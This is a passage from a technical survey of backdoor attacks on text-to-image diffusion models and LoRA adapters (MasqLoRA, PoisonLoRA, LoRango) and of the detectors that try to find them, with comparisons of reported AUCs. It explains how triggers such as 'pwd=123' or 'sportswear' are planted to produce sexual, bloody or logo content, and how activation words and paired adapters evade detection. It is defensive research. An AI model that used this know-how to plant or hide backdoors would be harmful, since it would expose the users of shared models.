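Adding 200 clean prompts should not turn an excellent detector into one that does worse than guessing. Li, Li and colleagues say that more prompts can enlarge the clean region, but this does not explain why performance recovers at 1,500. The training may be unstable, or the default settings may happen to suit the five attacks in the test. Either way, an operator could not count on an AUC of 95% against a new attack without further evidence.

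### Comparing successive noise predictions

All of these detectors need access to the model's internals. *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) considers an outside auditor to whom the service provider gives the denoiser's noise predictions during image generation, but not the model's weights. The auditor has more access than a black-box detector but less than a white-box one.

Their detector compares each prediction with the next one:

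$$\mathrm{TNC}_t=\mathrm{MSE}\big(\hat\epsilon_t,\;\hat\epsilon_{t-1}\big)$$

Here $\hat\epsilon_t$ is the noise prediction at step $t$, and $t$ counts down from 50 during rendering. With a clean prompt, successive predictions differ by a fairly predictable amount. A trigger can make this difference jump when it pulls the picture towards the attacker's target.

The auditor uses 500 clean prompts to calculate the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ at each step. The detector flags a prompt if the difference exceeds the following limit at any step from 50 down to 20:

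$$\tau_t=\mu_t+k_t\sigma_t,\qquad k_t=2.5+3.5\,\frac{\sigma_{\max}-\sigma_t}{\sigma_{\max}-\sigma_{\min}}$$

The multiplier $k_t$ is 2.5 at the step where clean prompts vary the most and 6 where they vary the least. A normally distributed value is more than 2.5 standard deviations above its mean 0.6% of the time. The detector makes 31 comparisons per prompt, so a fixed multiplier of 2.5 would produce at least one false alarm for about 18% of clean prompts if the comparisons were independent. A fixed multiplier of 6 would avoid most false alarms but miss more backdoors in the early steps.

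An attacker might try to confine the backdoor to the late steps that the detector ignores. When Wang, Gu and colleagues trained BadT2I only on those steps, the backdoor never produced its target, because the main content of the picture was already settled. They also trained a backdoor to keep successive predictions similar, which made detection harder but visibly damaged the model's pictures, including those from clean prompts.

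On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the detector averaged an AUC of 91% over five attacks, compared with 84% for NaviT2I in the same tests. The largest difference was on a DreamBooth personalization attack, where the detector scored 81% and NaviT2I scored 66%. That backdoor caused only small disturbances at the start and larger ones later, so a detector that reads only the first step can miss it.

The clean baseline has to match the service's rendering settings. The guidance scale, which controls how closely the picture follows the prompt, changes the size of the noise predictions. When Wang, Gu and colleagues used a baseline from one guidance scale to judge prompts rendered at another, detection got much worse. A service that lets users adjust this setting would need a separate baseline for each value.

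### Where the tests disagree

Several groups tested the same detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and their results sometimes conflict sharply. The table gives AUCs in percent. A range covers different versions of an attack, and a dash means the group did not report that combination.

| Detector | Tested by | Rickrolling | Villan-Diffusion | BadT2I | EvilEdit | Personal-ization | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
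| T2IShield, covariance | *Dynamic Attention Analysis* | 100 | 96 | 50 | 64 | – | 81 |
| | Zhai and colleagues | 80–94 | 93–98 | 62–71 | 58 | 69 | – |
| | Li, Li and colleagues | 100 | 96 | 100 | 45 | – | 6 |
| | Wang, Gu and colleagues | – | 86 | 51–58 | 50 | 69 | – |
| DAA-S | its designers | 100 | 99 | 61 | 80 | – | 98 |
| | Li, Li and colleagues | 96 | 82 | 97 | 77 | – | 78 |
| NaviT2I | its designers | 100 | 99–100 | 90–97 | 86 | 100 | – |
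| | Li, Li and colleagues | 100 | 100 | 100 | 71 | – | 55 |
| | Wang, Gu and colleagues | – | 100 | 86–95 | 75 | 66 | – |
| SET | its designers | 100 | 100 | 100 | 83 | – | 93 |
| Backdoor Sentinel | its designers | – | 100 | 96–97 | 80 | 81 | – |

DAA-S averaged about the same in both tests, but in the re-test it did much better on BadT2I and much worse on IBA and VillanDiffusion. The declines may be partly because the designers' test was easier, as it left out triggered prompts that had failed to produce the target. The improvement on BadT2I could be due to a different target. The designers used a version that replaces an object, while Li, Li and colleagues put the trigger into random captions, which suggests a target that can appear in any picture, such as a patch.

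The target cannot explain all the differences in results, though. T2IShield's covariance test scored 100% on BadT2I for Li, Li and colleagues, but 51% to 71% for the two groups known to have used a patch. The test relies on a trained classifier, so its score may depend on each group's training examples.

On IBA, the AUC was 6%, so far below 50% that the test must have separated triggered prompts from clean ones almost perfectly but rated the clean ones as more suspicious. IBA's trigger is a sentence structure, which changes the wording of the whole prompt, so the classifier may have responded to differences in wording or length that had little to do with the backdoor.

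The choice of clean prompts also affects the results for EvilEdit. Li, Li and colleagues compared triggered prompts about cats with random captions. Wang, Gu and colleagues compared prompts containing "beautiful dog" with prompts that did not mention dogs. In both cases, a detector could score well by reacting to the animal instead of the trigger. Zhai and colleagues avoided this by using captions about cats for both the triggered and the clean prompts. Even so, no detector in the table has an AUC above 86% on EvilEdit in any team's tests.

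NaviT2I has the best independent support on the older attacks, because two other groups also found that it detects VillanDiffusion almost perfectly and BadT2I well. Its results on personalization are less secure. Its designers tested a trigger that turns a car into a dog and kept only the prompts on which the attack worked, whereas Wang, Gu and colleagues planted a backdoor that turned a dog into a dog toy. For SET and Backdoor Sentinel, the only results come from their designers. The independent evidence for GrainPS concerns adapters, on which *TOKENSCANNER* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) measured an overall AUC of 78%.

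Most of these signals are harder to read in newer base models. On SDXL, Wang, Gu and colleagues measured an average AUC of 83% for their own detector and 76% for NaviT2I. Against the EvilEdit attack, the two scored 65% and 56%. T2IShield needs attention maps from an older type of denoiser, so it cannot run on Stable Diffusion 3. NaviT2I can, but its results depend on the attack. Its designers reported 100% and 83% for two versions of Rickrolling on Stable Diffusion 3.5, while Wang, Gu and colleagues found that it did no better than guessing against BadT2I on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Their own detector reached 83% to 92% on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, but only after they replaced the difference in noise predictions with the difference between successive noisy images.

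## What changes when the suspect is a style or character adapter

The detectors described so far compare a prompt's effect with what is normal for a clean model. Normal is hard to define for an adapter, because even a clean adapter is meant to change the model's pictures.

An oil-painting adapter called "bichu" has 1.1 million downloads on the sharing site Civitai. Typing its advertised activation word, also "bichu", gives the picture thick, visible brush strokes. A detector that isn't given this word finds a strange string that changes every picture in the same way, as a backdoor trigger might. In *Customization under Fire*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in this adapter and six other popular ones.

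### Activation words that look like triggers

The difference between an activation word and a trigger is whether the uploader has told users about it, and the weights don't record that. A detector can identify a word with a strong effect, but someone still has to check whether the adapter's description discloses it. Even an undisclosed word doesn't prove there is a backdoor. Qiu and colleagues note that uploaders may leave out other things too, such as that an adapter draws a real person.

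To identify what a clean adapter has learned, they look for the prompt whose pictures are most alike, differ most from the base model's, and depend most on the adapter's weight update. Chen and colleagues used nearly the same first two criteria to search for a hidden trigger, and the adapter's advertised style interfered with the search. The best prompt for one backdoored adapter was "stupid, issue, spare", which produced pictures in the adapter's own painting style although it didn't contain the activation word. The pictures also showed casual street clothes, which Chen and colleagues took as a trace of the backdoor, but the search never found the real trigger, "sportswear".

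UFID, which checks whether images stay alike, should have the same problem. Suppose a clean adapter draws an invented character, a woman with silver hair and a red coat, when the user types "mirael". UFID receives the prompt "mirael reading in a café", appends unrelated phrases and renders four pictures. Without the adapter, pictures of a woman reading in a café might have an average similarity of 0.78. With it, all four show the same face, hair and coat in the same drawing style, and the average might be 0.88. If the operator set the threshold at 0.82 using the base model, UFID would block this harmless prompt, and probably most others containing "mirael".

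The operator could instead set the threshold using prompts that contain "mirael", perhaps at 0.91. This would remove most of the false alarms but also make backdoors harder to catch. In the BlackMirror tests, replacing an object or adding a patch or style raised the average similarity by less than 0.02. A similar backdoor in this adapter would score about 0.90, below the threshold, and be missed. The similarities for "mirael" are invented to illustrate the argument.

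Other detectors could make the same mistake for different reasons. BlackMirror could flag the red coat, which the prompt never mentions, or the oil-painting style of "bichu". NaviT2I masks one word at a time, and masking the activation word would have an unusually large effect.

Liu and Zhang measured how often NaviT2I and GrainPS raise false alarms on clean adapters, using 840 popular public adapters and one harmless prompt for each. GrainPS wrongly flagged 18%. NaviT2I wrongly flagged 26%, more than twice the 11.5% expected from its usual threshold. The test doesn't show how much of NaviT2I's excess comes from activation words, since an adapter can also change the model's activations in other ways.

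A separate test by Liu and Zhang suggests that activation words can also hide a trigger. They included each adapter's activation word in the clean prompts used to set the threshold for their prompt-level detector. The detector then caught only 69% and 76% of the triggered prompts in two tests of the MasqLoRA attack, compared with at least 94% in every other test. They attribute the misses to the activation words, which also produce strong responses. But the detector caught every triggered prompt for the PoisonLoRA adapters, which they tested the same way. An activation word therefore seems to hide a trigger only when the trigger's response isn't much stronger than the activation word's.

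### What the 2026 attacks plant

Adding a backdoor to a small adapter is hard. In *When LoRA Betrays*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary adapters on pictures to produce a car for "car" and a cat, a dog or a plane for "cool car". The backdoor worked only about 5% of the time. The vectors for "car" and "cool car" are close together, and it is difficult for a low-rank update to map them to completely different results.

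The MasqLoRA attack avoids the problem by making the text encoder treat the trigger almost as if it were the target's name. The success rate rose to 99.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on SDXL, and "car" on its own still produced cars. A second test used MasqLoRA to hide six kinds of disturbing or sexual content in adapters for six art styles. Adding the trigger "high-quality" to a request for the advertised style produced the hidden content 75% to 88% of the time.

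MasqLoRA may not work as well on newer models. *LoRango* (2026) reports success rates of 90% on SDXL but 20% and 25% on two newer models, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, although each figure comes from only 20 images.

Chen and colleagues' PoisonLoRA attack has two forms. Concept hijacking affects ordinary users who happen to type a common word along with the adapter's activation word. In task injection, the user already knows the secret trigger and types it to generate content that the site prohibits, while the adapter works as advertised for everyone else. The table gives the range of success rates across five adapters for each target.

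| Form | Trigger | Target | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept hijacking | "sportswear" | Nike logo | 91–96% |
| Concept hijacking | "sexy" | web address printed on the picture | 86–98% |
| Task injection | "pwd=123" | sexual images | 85–99% |
| Task injection | "pwd=456" | bloody images | 90–100% |

The rates for concept hijacking are for prompts that also contain the activation word, and those for task injection are for prompts without it. The activation word can change the rate a lot. In one adapter, "sexy" produced the web address 98% of the time with the activation word but 11% without it. In another, the key for bloody images worked 98% of the time alone but 28% with the activation word. A defender who tests possible triggers by rendering pictures should therefore try each one with and without the activation word, which doubles the work.

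Chen and colleagues privately uploaded adapters with hijacked concepts to Civitai and Liblib, another sharing site, and both accepted them. The sites checked the preview images and whether the file copied an existing one, but not what the weights could do.

*LoRango* splits the backdoor between two adapters. Each has its own advertised function and appears harmless alone, but loading both changes what the model draws, whatever the prompt says. The first adapter adds a faint signal to the denoiser's internal features. The second contains two branches that cancel each other out unless that signal is present. In simplified form, the second adapter's hidden contribution is

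$$R\approx v\,\big[\phi(b+\delta)-\phi(b)\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is a nonlinear function already built into the denoiser, $b$ is its normal input, $\delta$ is the shift caused by the first adapter, and $v$ is the change the attacker wants. Without the first adapter, $\delta$ is zero and the two terms cancel.

When loaded together, the two adapters produced the backdoor's target 97.9% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 98.7% on SDXL. Either adapter alone produced it between 2.8% and 4.6% of the time. In a test with four pairs, combining adapters from different pairs activated a backdoor only 0.5% of the time.

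In this attack, the partner adapter acts as the trigger. Once a user has loaded both files, every prompt is affected, so the usual division between clean and triggered prompts doesn't apply. Masking a word wouldn't turn the backdoor off, and a detector calibrated on the loaded pair would treat the backdoored behaviour as normal.

A defender could look for an effect that appears only when the two adapters are together. Let $y_{12}$ be the rate at which some result appears with both adapters, $y_1$ and $y_2$ the rates with one, and $y_0$ the rate with neither. Adapting the definition in *LoRango*, the interaction is

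$$I=y_{12}-y_1-y_2+y_0$$

If the adapters' effects are additive, $I$ is zero. On SDXL, the target rates were 98.7% for the pair and 2.8% and 3.4% for the single adapters. If the target never appears when no adapter is loaded, $I$ is 92.5 percentage points. It is hard to know which pairs to test and what result to look for. A site with 10,000 adapters has almost 50 million possible pairs.

### Prompt-level detectors with the true trigger

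For single adapters, the easiest test is to give a detector the trigger and see whether it flags it. Liu and Zhang ran this test for 15 attack settings. For each backdoored model, they used 1,000 clean prompts to set the detectors' thresholds, then tested the detectors on 500 clean and 500 triggered prompts. The table shows the four settings that use MasqLoRA or PoisonLoRA. Each cell gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate.

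| Detector | MasqLoRA, object | MasqLoRA, style | PoisonLoRA, concept hijacking | PoisonLoRA, task injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaviT2I | 52.4% / 11.2% | 94.6% / 9.6% | 4.2% / 7.6% | 47.0% / 12.0% |
| SET | 17.8% / 8.2% | 23.6% / 10.2% | 33.6% / 5.6% | 21.6% / 7.2% |
| GrainPS | 12.4% / 12.4% | 89.0% / 15.6% | 35.0% / 18.2% | 32.2% / 12.0% |
| DAA-S | 5.8% / 4.4% | 10.6% / 4.4% | 0.2% / 3.2% | 6.0% / 6.0% |

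NaviT2I caught almost all of the MasqLoRA style prompts but only 4.2% of the concept-hijacking prompts, which is lower than its false positive rate on clean prompts. A different threshold would not have helped, because its AUC on concept hijacking was 50%, the same as guessing. None of the four detectors caught more than 35% of the concept-hijacking prompts.

Averaging the AUCs that Liu and Zhang report gives 77.6% for NaviT2I on these four settings and 90.2% on the other eleven. For SET, the averages are 64.9% and 84.8%.

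These averages don't prove that the adapter format itself makes backdoors harder to detect, because the four settings also use newer attacks, and their clean prompts contain activation words, unlike the clean prompts for attacks on full models. A second test by Liu and Zhang helps to separate these explanations. They packaged two older attacks, Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, as adapters and gave NaviT2I one triggered prompt for each. It caught 90% to 92% of them, so the file format alone doesn't defeat the detector. In the same test, NaviT2I caught only 1.7% of the adapters that used PoisonLoRA's concept hijacking.

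One possible reason is that the activation word can have a larger effect than the trigger, which keeps the trigger from changing the score. NaviT2I scores a prompt by dividing the largest effect of masking any word by a typical effect in the same prompt. Suppose a clean prompt has six words with effects of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 4.0, and the last is the activation word. The typical effect is 1.0, so the score is 4.0. If a trigger with an effect of 2.5 replaces the fifth word, the largest and typical effects don't change, so the score is still 4.0.

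Liu and Zhang's results on locating triggers fit this explanation. When they gave NaviT2I a prompt containing the trigger, it picked out the right word for all the MasqLoRA adapters but only 7% of the concept-hijacking ones. For task injection, it succeeded 17% of the time. In the last two cases, NaviT2I usually pointed to the wrong word, but the figures don't show whether that word was the activation word.

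The two tests gave different results for MasqLoRA's object backdoors. NaviT2I caught 97% of 120 adapters when given one prompt from each, but only 52% of the prompts in the 500-prompt test. Its false positive rate was also higher in the first test, at 26% compared with 11%. A stricter threshold in the second test could explain both differences, and activation words in the calibration prompts may have made it stricter.

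### What a known base model and a separate update offer

Adapters also give the defender an advantage when the base model is public. The defender can render the same prompt from the same starting noise with and without the adapter, and any difference between the pictures comes from the adapter. With a full model of unknown origin, there may be no clean version to compare it with.

Lyu and colleagues propose using the base model to look for words whose meaning the adapter has changed. The method compares the similarity between "car" and "cool car" with and without the adapter loaded. A clean adapter should change the similarity only slightly. In their example, MasqLoRA sharply reduced it at the word "cool", in both the text encoder and the denoiser.

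This method resembles GrainPS, but it uses the clean base model as the reference instead of BERT, a separate language model. The base model should be a better reference because it shows how the same network treats the words without the adapter. But Lyu and colleagues give no detection or false alarm rates. They also suggest testing common words related to the adapter's subject, which would miss a key such as "pwd=123".

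The adapter file also isolates the suspicious part of the weights, the update $\Delta W$. Qiu and colleagues write the size of its effect on an input vector $u$ in terms of the update's singular values $\sigma_j$ and right singular vectors $v_j$, which give the strength and direction of each part of the update:

$$\lVert\Delta W u\rVert_2^2=\sum_j \sigma_j^2\,(v_j^\top u)^2$$

Suppose an update has two directions with strengths 3 and 1. A word whose vector has components 0.8 and 0.1 along them gets a squared response of $9\times0.64+1\times0.01=5.77$. A word with components 0.1 and 0.1 gets 0.10. The defender can calculate this for any word without generating an image. However, a high value could equally indicate an activation word or a trigger.

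Some detectors judge an adapter from its weights without testing any words. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the update to each of four kinds of attention matrix with five statistics. A simple classifier trained on the resulting 20 numbers correctly labelled every test adapter for three language models. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also studies language models but aims to remove the backdoor. It finds that a backdoor distorts the directions of an adapter's update relative to the base model, and it corrects those directions in under 20 seconds without changing the base model's weights.

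Results on image adapters are weaker. Chen and colleagues trained PEFTGuard, another detector that uses only the weights, on 200 clean adapters and 200 with PoisonLoRA backdoors, then tested it on 50 of each. At its best, it was 84% accurate on targets it had seen in training and 78% accurate on new ones. It flagged every backdoored adapter, but it also flagged 16 of the 50 clean adapters in the first case and 22 in the second. A sharing site could not reasonably reject 32% to 44% of its clean uploads, though it might use such a detector to choose files for closer inspection.

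PEFTGuard did no better than guessing when it used only the updates to the query matrices. That makes sense for a text trigger, since the queries don't come from the prompt. But a detector that used only the keys and values wouldn't examine the weights that carry *LoRango*'s hidden signal, which are in other layers.

### Different base models and loading strengths

A sharing site can test an adapter with one base model, but users may load it with another. Many popular base models are modified versions of Stable Diffusion, and adapters and their backdoors often work on several of them. Chen and colleagues planted PoisonLoRA backdoors using DreamShaper and tried them on seven related models, with success rates between 83% and 100%. The paired adapters in *LoRango* still worked 95% to 100% of the time on a modified version of SDXL.

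A backdoor that works on many base models may show up in a test on just one, which can help defenders. But the clean and adapter-loaded pictures must come from the same base model, or the comparison will include differences the adapter didn't cause. If someone has merged the adapter into a base model and shared the result as a full model, the defender has to identify that base model to recover the adapter's update by subtraction.

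Users can also choose how strongly to apply an adapter. At a loading strength of $\alpha$, the layer uses $W_0+\alpha\Delta W$. A backdoor that nearly always works at full strength can be almost inactive at half strength, as Chen and colleagues found for two adapters:

| Loading strength | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloody images, adapter "3DM" | 8% | 30% | 56% | 76% | 94% | 98% |
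| Nike logo, adapter "KoreanDoll" | 32% | 46% | 60% | 74% | 82% | 90% |

If the trigger succeeds 8% of the time, a defender who has the exact trigger and renders five pictures will miss the target about 66% of the time ($0.92^5$). Testing every adapter at a strength of 1 isn't enough, because the file's maker can multiply all its weights by a constant. The uploader's recommended strength is a better starting point, but users don't have to follow it.

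Calculations on the weights are less sensitive to this setting. If the adapter leaves the text encoder unchanged, doubling $\alpha$ doubles the adapter's effect on the keys and values for every word. The word with the largest response therefore stays the same, but a threshold on response size would need adjusting.

### Merging and loading several adapters

People often load several adapters together, or merge them into one file and share it. In the simplest case, the merged update is a weighted sum, $a_1\Delta W_1+a_2\Delta W_2$. If one of the original adapters had a backdoor, the merged file may have it too, and the person who uploads it may not know. Finding a backdoor in a merged adapter therefore doesn't show who planted it.

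Chen and colleagues merged a backdoored "bichu" adapter with a clean one. With equal weights, the trigger "sexy" still produced the web address 97% of the time when the prompt contained both activation words. When the clean adapter had 1.5 times the weight, the rate fell to 73%. The rate was 22% when the prompt contained the clean adapter's activation word but not "bichu". Someone testing the merged file could easily miss the backdoor by choosing the wrong activation word.

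In another test, they merged a backdoored adapter with one clean adapter after another, and the backdoored adapter still produced its target in every picture after five rounds of merging. This is surprising given how much a single clean adapter at 1.5 times the weight reduced the success rate. The second test used different clean adapters and Civitai's own image service, so the two results aren't directly comparable. It also used only 100 pictures per setting, compared with 500 in the first.

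Other attacks also work when several adapters are loaded together. Lyu and colleagues loaded up to four MasqLoRA adapters at once. The attack's success rate fell from 99.8% to 91.6% for objects and from 81.4% to 65.5% for styles, and ordinary pictures matched their prompts less well. With four unrelated adapters added, the pairs in *LoRango* still succeeded 87% to 99% of the time.

These experiments measured whether the backdoor survived, not whether a detector could still find it. Merging probably makes detection harder, because the new file has several activation words and the trigger accounts for a smaller part of the total update. A service that lets users combine adapters would also have to decide what counts as normal for each combination, because a threshold set for one adapter could be wrong once the user adds another.

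### Triggers that are ordinary words

Words such as "sportswear", "cool" and "high-quality" don't look odd in a prompt the way a secret key such as "pwd=123" does, and a service can't block them without also blocking many harmless requests.

An ordinary word may also produce the target in a clean model. Without an adapter, DreamShaper drew a Nike logo for 13.8% of prompts containing "sportswear", and with clean adapters it did so for 4% to 11%. One logo is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor. In ten pictures, a defender would expect one or two logos from DreamShaper alone and about nine from an adapter with a hijacked concept. The difference is easy to see, but only if the defender already suspects the word and knows to count logos.

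Ordinary triggers also have a disadvantage for the attacker, because users will type them by accident. People who ask for a cool car and keep getting a cat will soon notice something is wrong with the adapter. Users are much less likely to complain about a logo on sportswear, which is also the kind of target that the prompt-level detectors missed most often.

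## Scanning the vocabulary for trigger words through an adapter's weights

A sharing site has no reason to try the word "sportswear" on an oil-painting adapter unless it tries every word. CLIP's vocabulary has 49,408 tokens, according to Hugging Face's documentation, so testing each token with just one image would take 49,408 images per adapter. There are $49{,}408^2$, or about 2.44 billion, possible two-token sequences and about 120 trillion three-token sequences.

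Gradient descent can't adjust words the way it adjusts a noise pattern, so a search has to try candidates one by one. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of candidates by building the trigger one token at a time, using a language model that labels reviews as positive or negative. Their search adds each token to reviews of one class and keeps the 20 tokens that push the model most strongly towards the other label. It then tries to extend each one with every other token. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, searching for two-token triggers this way takes at most about 1.2 million trials instead of 900 million.

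The hidden trigger was "Tell me seriously." The token "seriously" ranked in the top five for all five backdoored models, and the full phrase in the top three for two of them. But each model had only two possible answers, so Li, Yang and colleagues could test each as the target. They also had to penalize words such as "magnificent", which make a review sound positive without any backdoor. A text-to-image model has no short list of possible targets, and almost every word is supposed to change the picture.

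### How training leaves a trace of the trigger

A defender can probe an adapter without generating images by multiplying its update $\Delta W$ by a token's vector. TokenScanner, a detector that Liu and Zhang published in September 2026, does this for every token in the vocabulary. It requires the adapter's weights, the base model and a set of clean adapters for comparison, but no knowledge of the trigger or target and no examples of backdoored adapters.

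Liu and Zhang expect the trigger to stand out because the update responds more strongly to it the more training prompts contain it, an effect they call trigger exposure amplification.

Their derivation considers one key or value matrix in the denoiser's cross-attention layers. In training example $i$, the trigger's vector is $h_i=\bar h+e_i$. The part $\bar h$ is the same in every prompt, and $e_i$ depends on the surrounding words. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output for the trigger. The gradient with respect to $\Delta W$ is then $g_ih_i^\top$. Suppose a share $\rho$ of the $N$ training prompts contains the trigger, so that $n=\rho N$ examples contribute. With learning rate $\eta$, their contributions add up to

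$$\Delta W\approx-\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}g_i(\bar h+e_i)^\top=-\eta\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}g_i\Big)\bar h^\top-\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}g_ie_i^\top$$

Every example adds to the first term in the same direction, $\bar h$. The second term mixes different contexts, which should partly cancel. Dropping it and writing $s=-\eta\sum_i g_i$ leaves an update of rank one. Its response to a token with vector $h$ is

$$\Delta W h\approx s\,(\bar h^\top h),\qquad \lVert\Delta W h\rVert_2\approx\lVert s\rVert_2\,\big|\bar h^\top h\big|$$

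The response therefore depends on how closely the token's vector aligns with the trigger's. Suppose $\lVert s\rVert_2=2$, the trigger has an alignment $\bar h^\top h$ of 0.9, and an unrelated word such as "umbrella" has one of 0.1. The update's response is then 1.8 for the trigger and 0.2 for "umbrella".

More exposure can move the trigger up the ranking only because the adapter has also learned other things. In the formula alone, doubling $\lVert s\rVert_2$ doubles the response to every word, which leaves the order unchanged. Suppose the adapter's activation word has a response of 1.0, and each training example with the trigger adds 0.05 to $\lVert s\rVert_2$. After 10 such examples, the trigger's response is $0.5\times0.9=0.45$, below that of the activation word. After 30, it is 1.35, above that of the activation word. Liu and Zhang varied the exposure for one representative case of each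 attack and found that the trigger generally moved towards the top as exposure increased.

The derivation is about repetition, so it applies equally to the activation word, which also recurs in the training prompts. It simplifies by assuming that plain gradient descent adjusts $\Delta W$ directly, while LoRA training adjusts the two smaller matrices $A$ and $B$.

It also does not cover PoisonLoRA's task injection, in which the attacker edits the key and value weights without any training images. Chen and colleagues describe an edit that makes the keys and values computed for the secret key match those of a prohibited word, while a penalty keeps those of ordinary prompts unchanged. However the attacker made it, an update that changes the keys and values a lot for one input and very little for others has to respond mainly to that input. This may be the more general reason why the trigger stands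 out, because trained backdoors also have to leave ordinary prompts alone.

### From token scores to a verdict

TokenScanner puts each token $w$ into four templates: "a photo of", "a person with", "an object near" and "a landscape containing", each followed by the token. Let $h(w,p)$ be the vector that the base model's text encoder produces for the token in template $p$. TokenScanner multiplies it by the key and value updates in every cross-attention layer $\ell$ and takes the median over templates and layers:

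$$S_{\text{den}}(w)=\underset{p,\,\ell}{\mathrm{median}}\;\Big(\lVert\Delta W_{K,\ell}\,h(w,p)\rVert_2\;\lVert\Delta W_{V,\ell}\,h(w,p)\rVert_2\Big)$$

Multiplying the two responses increases the contrast. If the key and value updates both behave as in the rank-one example, the trigger scores $1.8^2=3.24$ and "umbrella" scores $0.2^2=0.04$, so the trigger's score is 81 times as high. Taking the median keeps one unusual template or layer from determining the score.

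Some adapters change the text encoder, either alone or together with the denoiser. For these, TokenScanner measures how far the adapter moves each token's vector, from $h(w,p)$ to $h'(w,p)$:

$$S_{\text{enc}}(w)=\underset{p}{\mathrm{median}}\;\lVert h'(w,p)-h(w,p)\rVert_2$$

These scores rank the tokens within an adapter, but any adapter has a highest-ranked token, including a clean one. To judge the denoiser part of an adapter $L$, TokenScanner therefore checks how concentrated the scores are at the top of the ranking. With $U_5$ and $U_{20}$ denoting the five and twenty highest-scoring tokens,

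$$A_{\text{den}}(L)=\frac{\sum_{w\in U_5}S_{\text{den}}(w)}{\sum_{w\in U_{20}}S_{\text{den}}(w)}$$

If all twenty tokens have the same score, the ratio is 0.25, its lowest possible value. If the top five score 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5 and the other fifteen score 1 each, the ratio is $35/50=0.70$. For the text encoder, the overall score $A_{\text{enc}}(L)$ is the highest token score.

The two overall scores have different scales, so TokenScanner converts each to a percentile, which is the share of clean reference adapters that score no higher than the suspect. It uses separate reference sets for adapters that change the denoiser, the text encoder or both. If an adapter changes both, TokenScanner uses the larger of its two percentiles. For example, an adapter whose denoiser score is at the 97th percentile and whose encoder score is at the 60th gets 0.97.

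TokenScanner flags an adapter if this final score reaches the 90th percentile of the reference adapters' final scores. Taking the larger of two percentiles raises clean adapters' scores too, so the cutoff for adapters that change both parts is higher than 0.90. If the two percentiles were independent, the cutoff would be $\sqrt{0.9}\approx0.95$. In every case, the rule should wrongly flag about one in ten clean adapters, provided they resemble the reference set.

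### Results on 1,680 adapters

Liu and Zhang tested TokenScanner on 840 backdoored adapters, 120 for each of seven attack settings, and 840 popular public adapters, which they treated as clean. All the adapters were for Stable Diffusion 1.5 or closely related models. TokenScanner flagged 96.55% of the backdoored adapters and 10.95% of the public ones, with an AUC of 95.96%. NaviT2I flagged 73% of the backdoored adapters, even though it was given a prompt containing the trigger. The table shows TokenScanner's results for each setting.

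| Attack setting | Part changed | Flagged | Trigger ranked first | Trigger in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MasqLoRA, object | both | 100% | 74.2% | 99.2% |
| MasqLoRA, style | both | 100% | 82.5% | 100% |
| PoisonLoRA, concept hijacking | denoiser | 95.8% | 82.5% | 98.3% |
| PoisonLoRA, task injection | denoiser | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | denoiser | 80.0% | 86.7% | 98.3% |
| Rickrolling, attribute | text encoder | 100% | 100% | 100% |
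| Rickrolling, hidden prompt | text encoder | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All | | 96.55% | 89.4% | 99.4% |

The result for concept hijacking is the most striking, because the prompt-level detectors missed most or nearly all of those backdoors even when the prompt contained the trigger. VillanDiffusion accounts for 24 of the 29 adapters that TokenScanner missed. Its triggers still ranked in the top five 98% of the time, so a trigger can stand out within an adapter even when the adapter's scores are no more concentrated than those of many clean adapters. A defender could therefore also test the top five words of an unflagged adapter by generating images with and without each one.

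The 99.4% figure comes from at most 39 different triggers, far fewer than 840, because each setting used only five or six and combined them with different targets and source adapters. The definition of success is also generous, since finding any one token of a multi-token trigger counts. For "pwd=123", that could mean finding "pwd" and still having to work out the rest, although Liu and Zhang found that most of the fragments they recovered could activate the backdoor.

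A high detection rate could also come from how the researchers trained the backdoored adapters. To check, they trained 120 clean adapters for each of six settings, with the same configuration but no backdoor. Task injection has no such control because it edits an existing adapter. TokenScanner flagged none of the 720 clean adapters, which is good evidence that the backdoor raises the scores, not the training configuration. But zero isn't a realistic false positive rate, because the 90th-percentile threshold should have flagged about 72 of these controls if they had scored like the reference adapters. They were evidently more uniform than the adapters people share online.

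### What happens with different settings

Liu and Zhang repeated the main test with one setting changed at a time:

| Change | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.55% | 10.95% |
| Highest denoiser token score instead of the ratio | 98.10% | 12.38% |
| Average of the top five instead of the ratio | 97.98% | 12.62% |
| Ratio of top 3 to top 12 | 92.62% | 11.19% |
| Ratio of top 8 to top 32 | 94.64% | 10.95% |
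| One template | 95.00% | 8.21% |
| No template | 58.57% | 9.29% |
| Threshold at the 85th percentile | 96.67% | 14.52% |
| Threshold at the 95th percentile | 84.29% | 5.24% |

Using the highest token score, or the average of the top five, detects more backdoors, including every VillanDiffusion adapter. Liu and Zhang rejected both because these scores also grow with the size of the training set. They had trained the VillanDiffusion adapters on far more data than is typical for public adapters, so a detector could score well by recognizing large training sets. The ratio is less sensitive to training set size because it depends only on how the scores compare with one another. The text-encoder score uses the raw maximum, so the same concern applies to it, though it flagged none of the matched controls for those attacks.

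Scanning each token on its own, without a template, misses 41% of the backdoored adapters. Adding one template eliminates most of these misses. Using four templates instead of one catches 13 more backdoored adapters but wrongly flags 23 more clean ones, so four isn't clearly the better choice.

The threshold matters most. Moving it from the 90th to the 95th percentile cuts false alarms from 92 to 44 but raises missed backdoors from 29 to 132. About a hundred backdoored adapters therefore score between the 90th and 95th percentiles of clean ones. Sites that need a much lower false positive rate would detect substantially fewer backdoors, which isn't apparent from the AUC of 96%.

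### When hundreds of words respond

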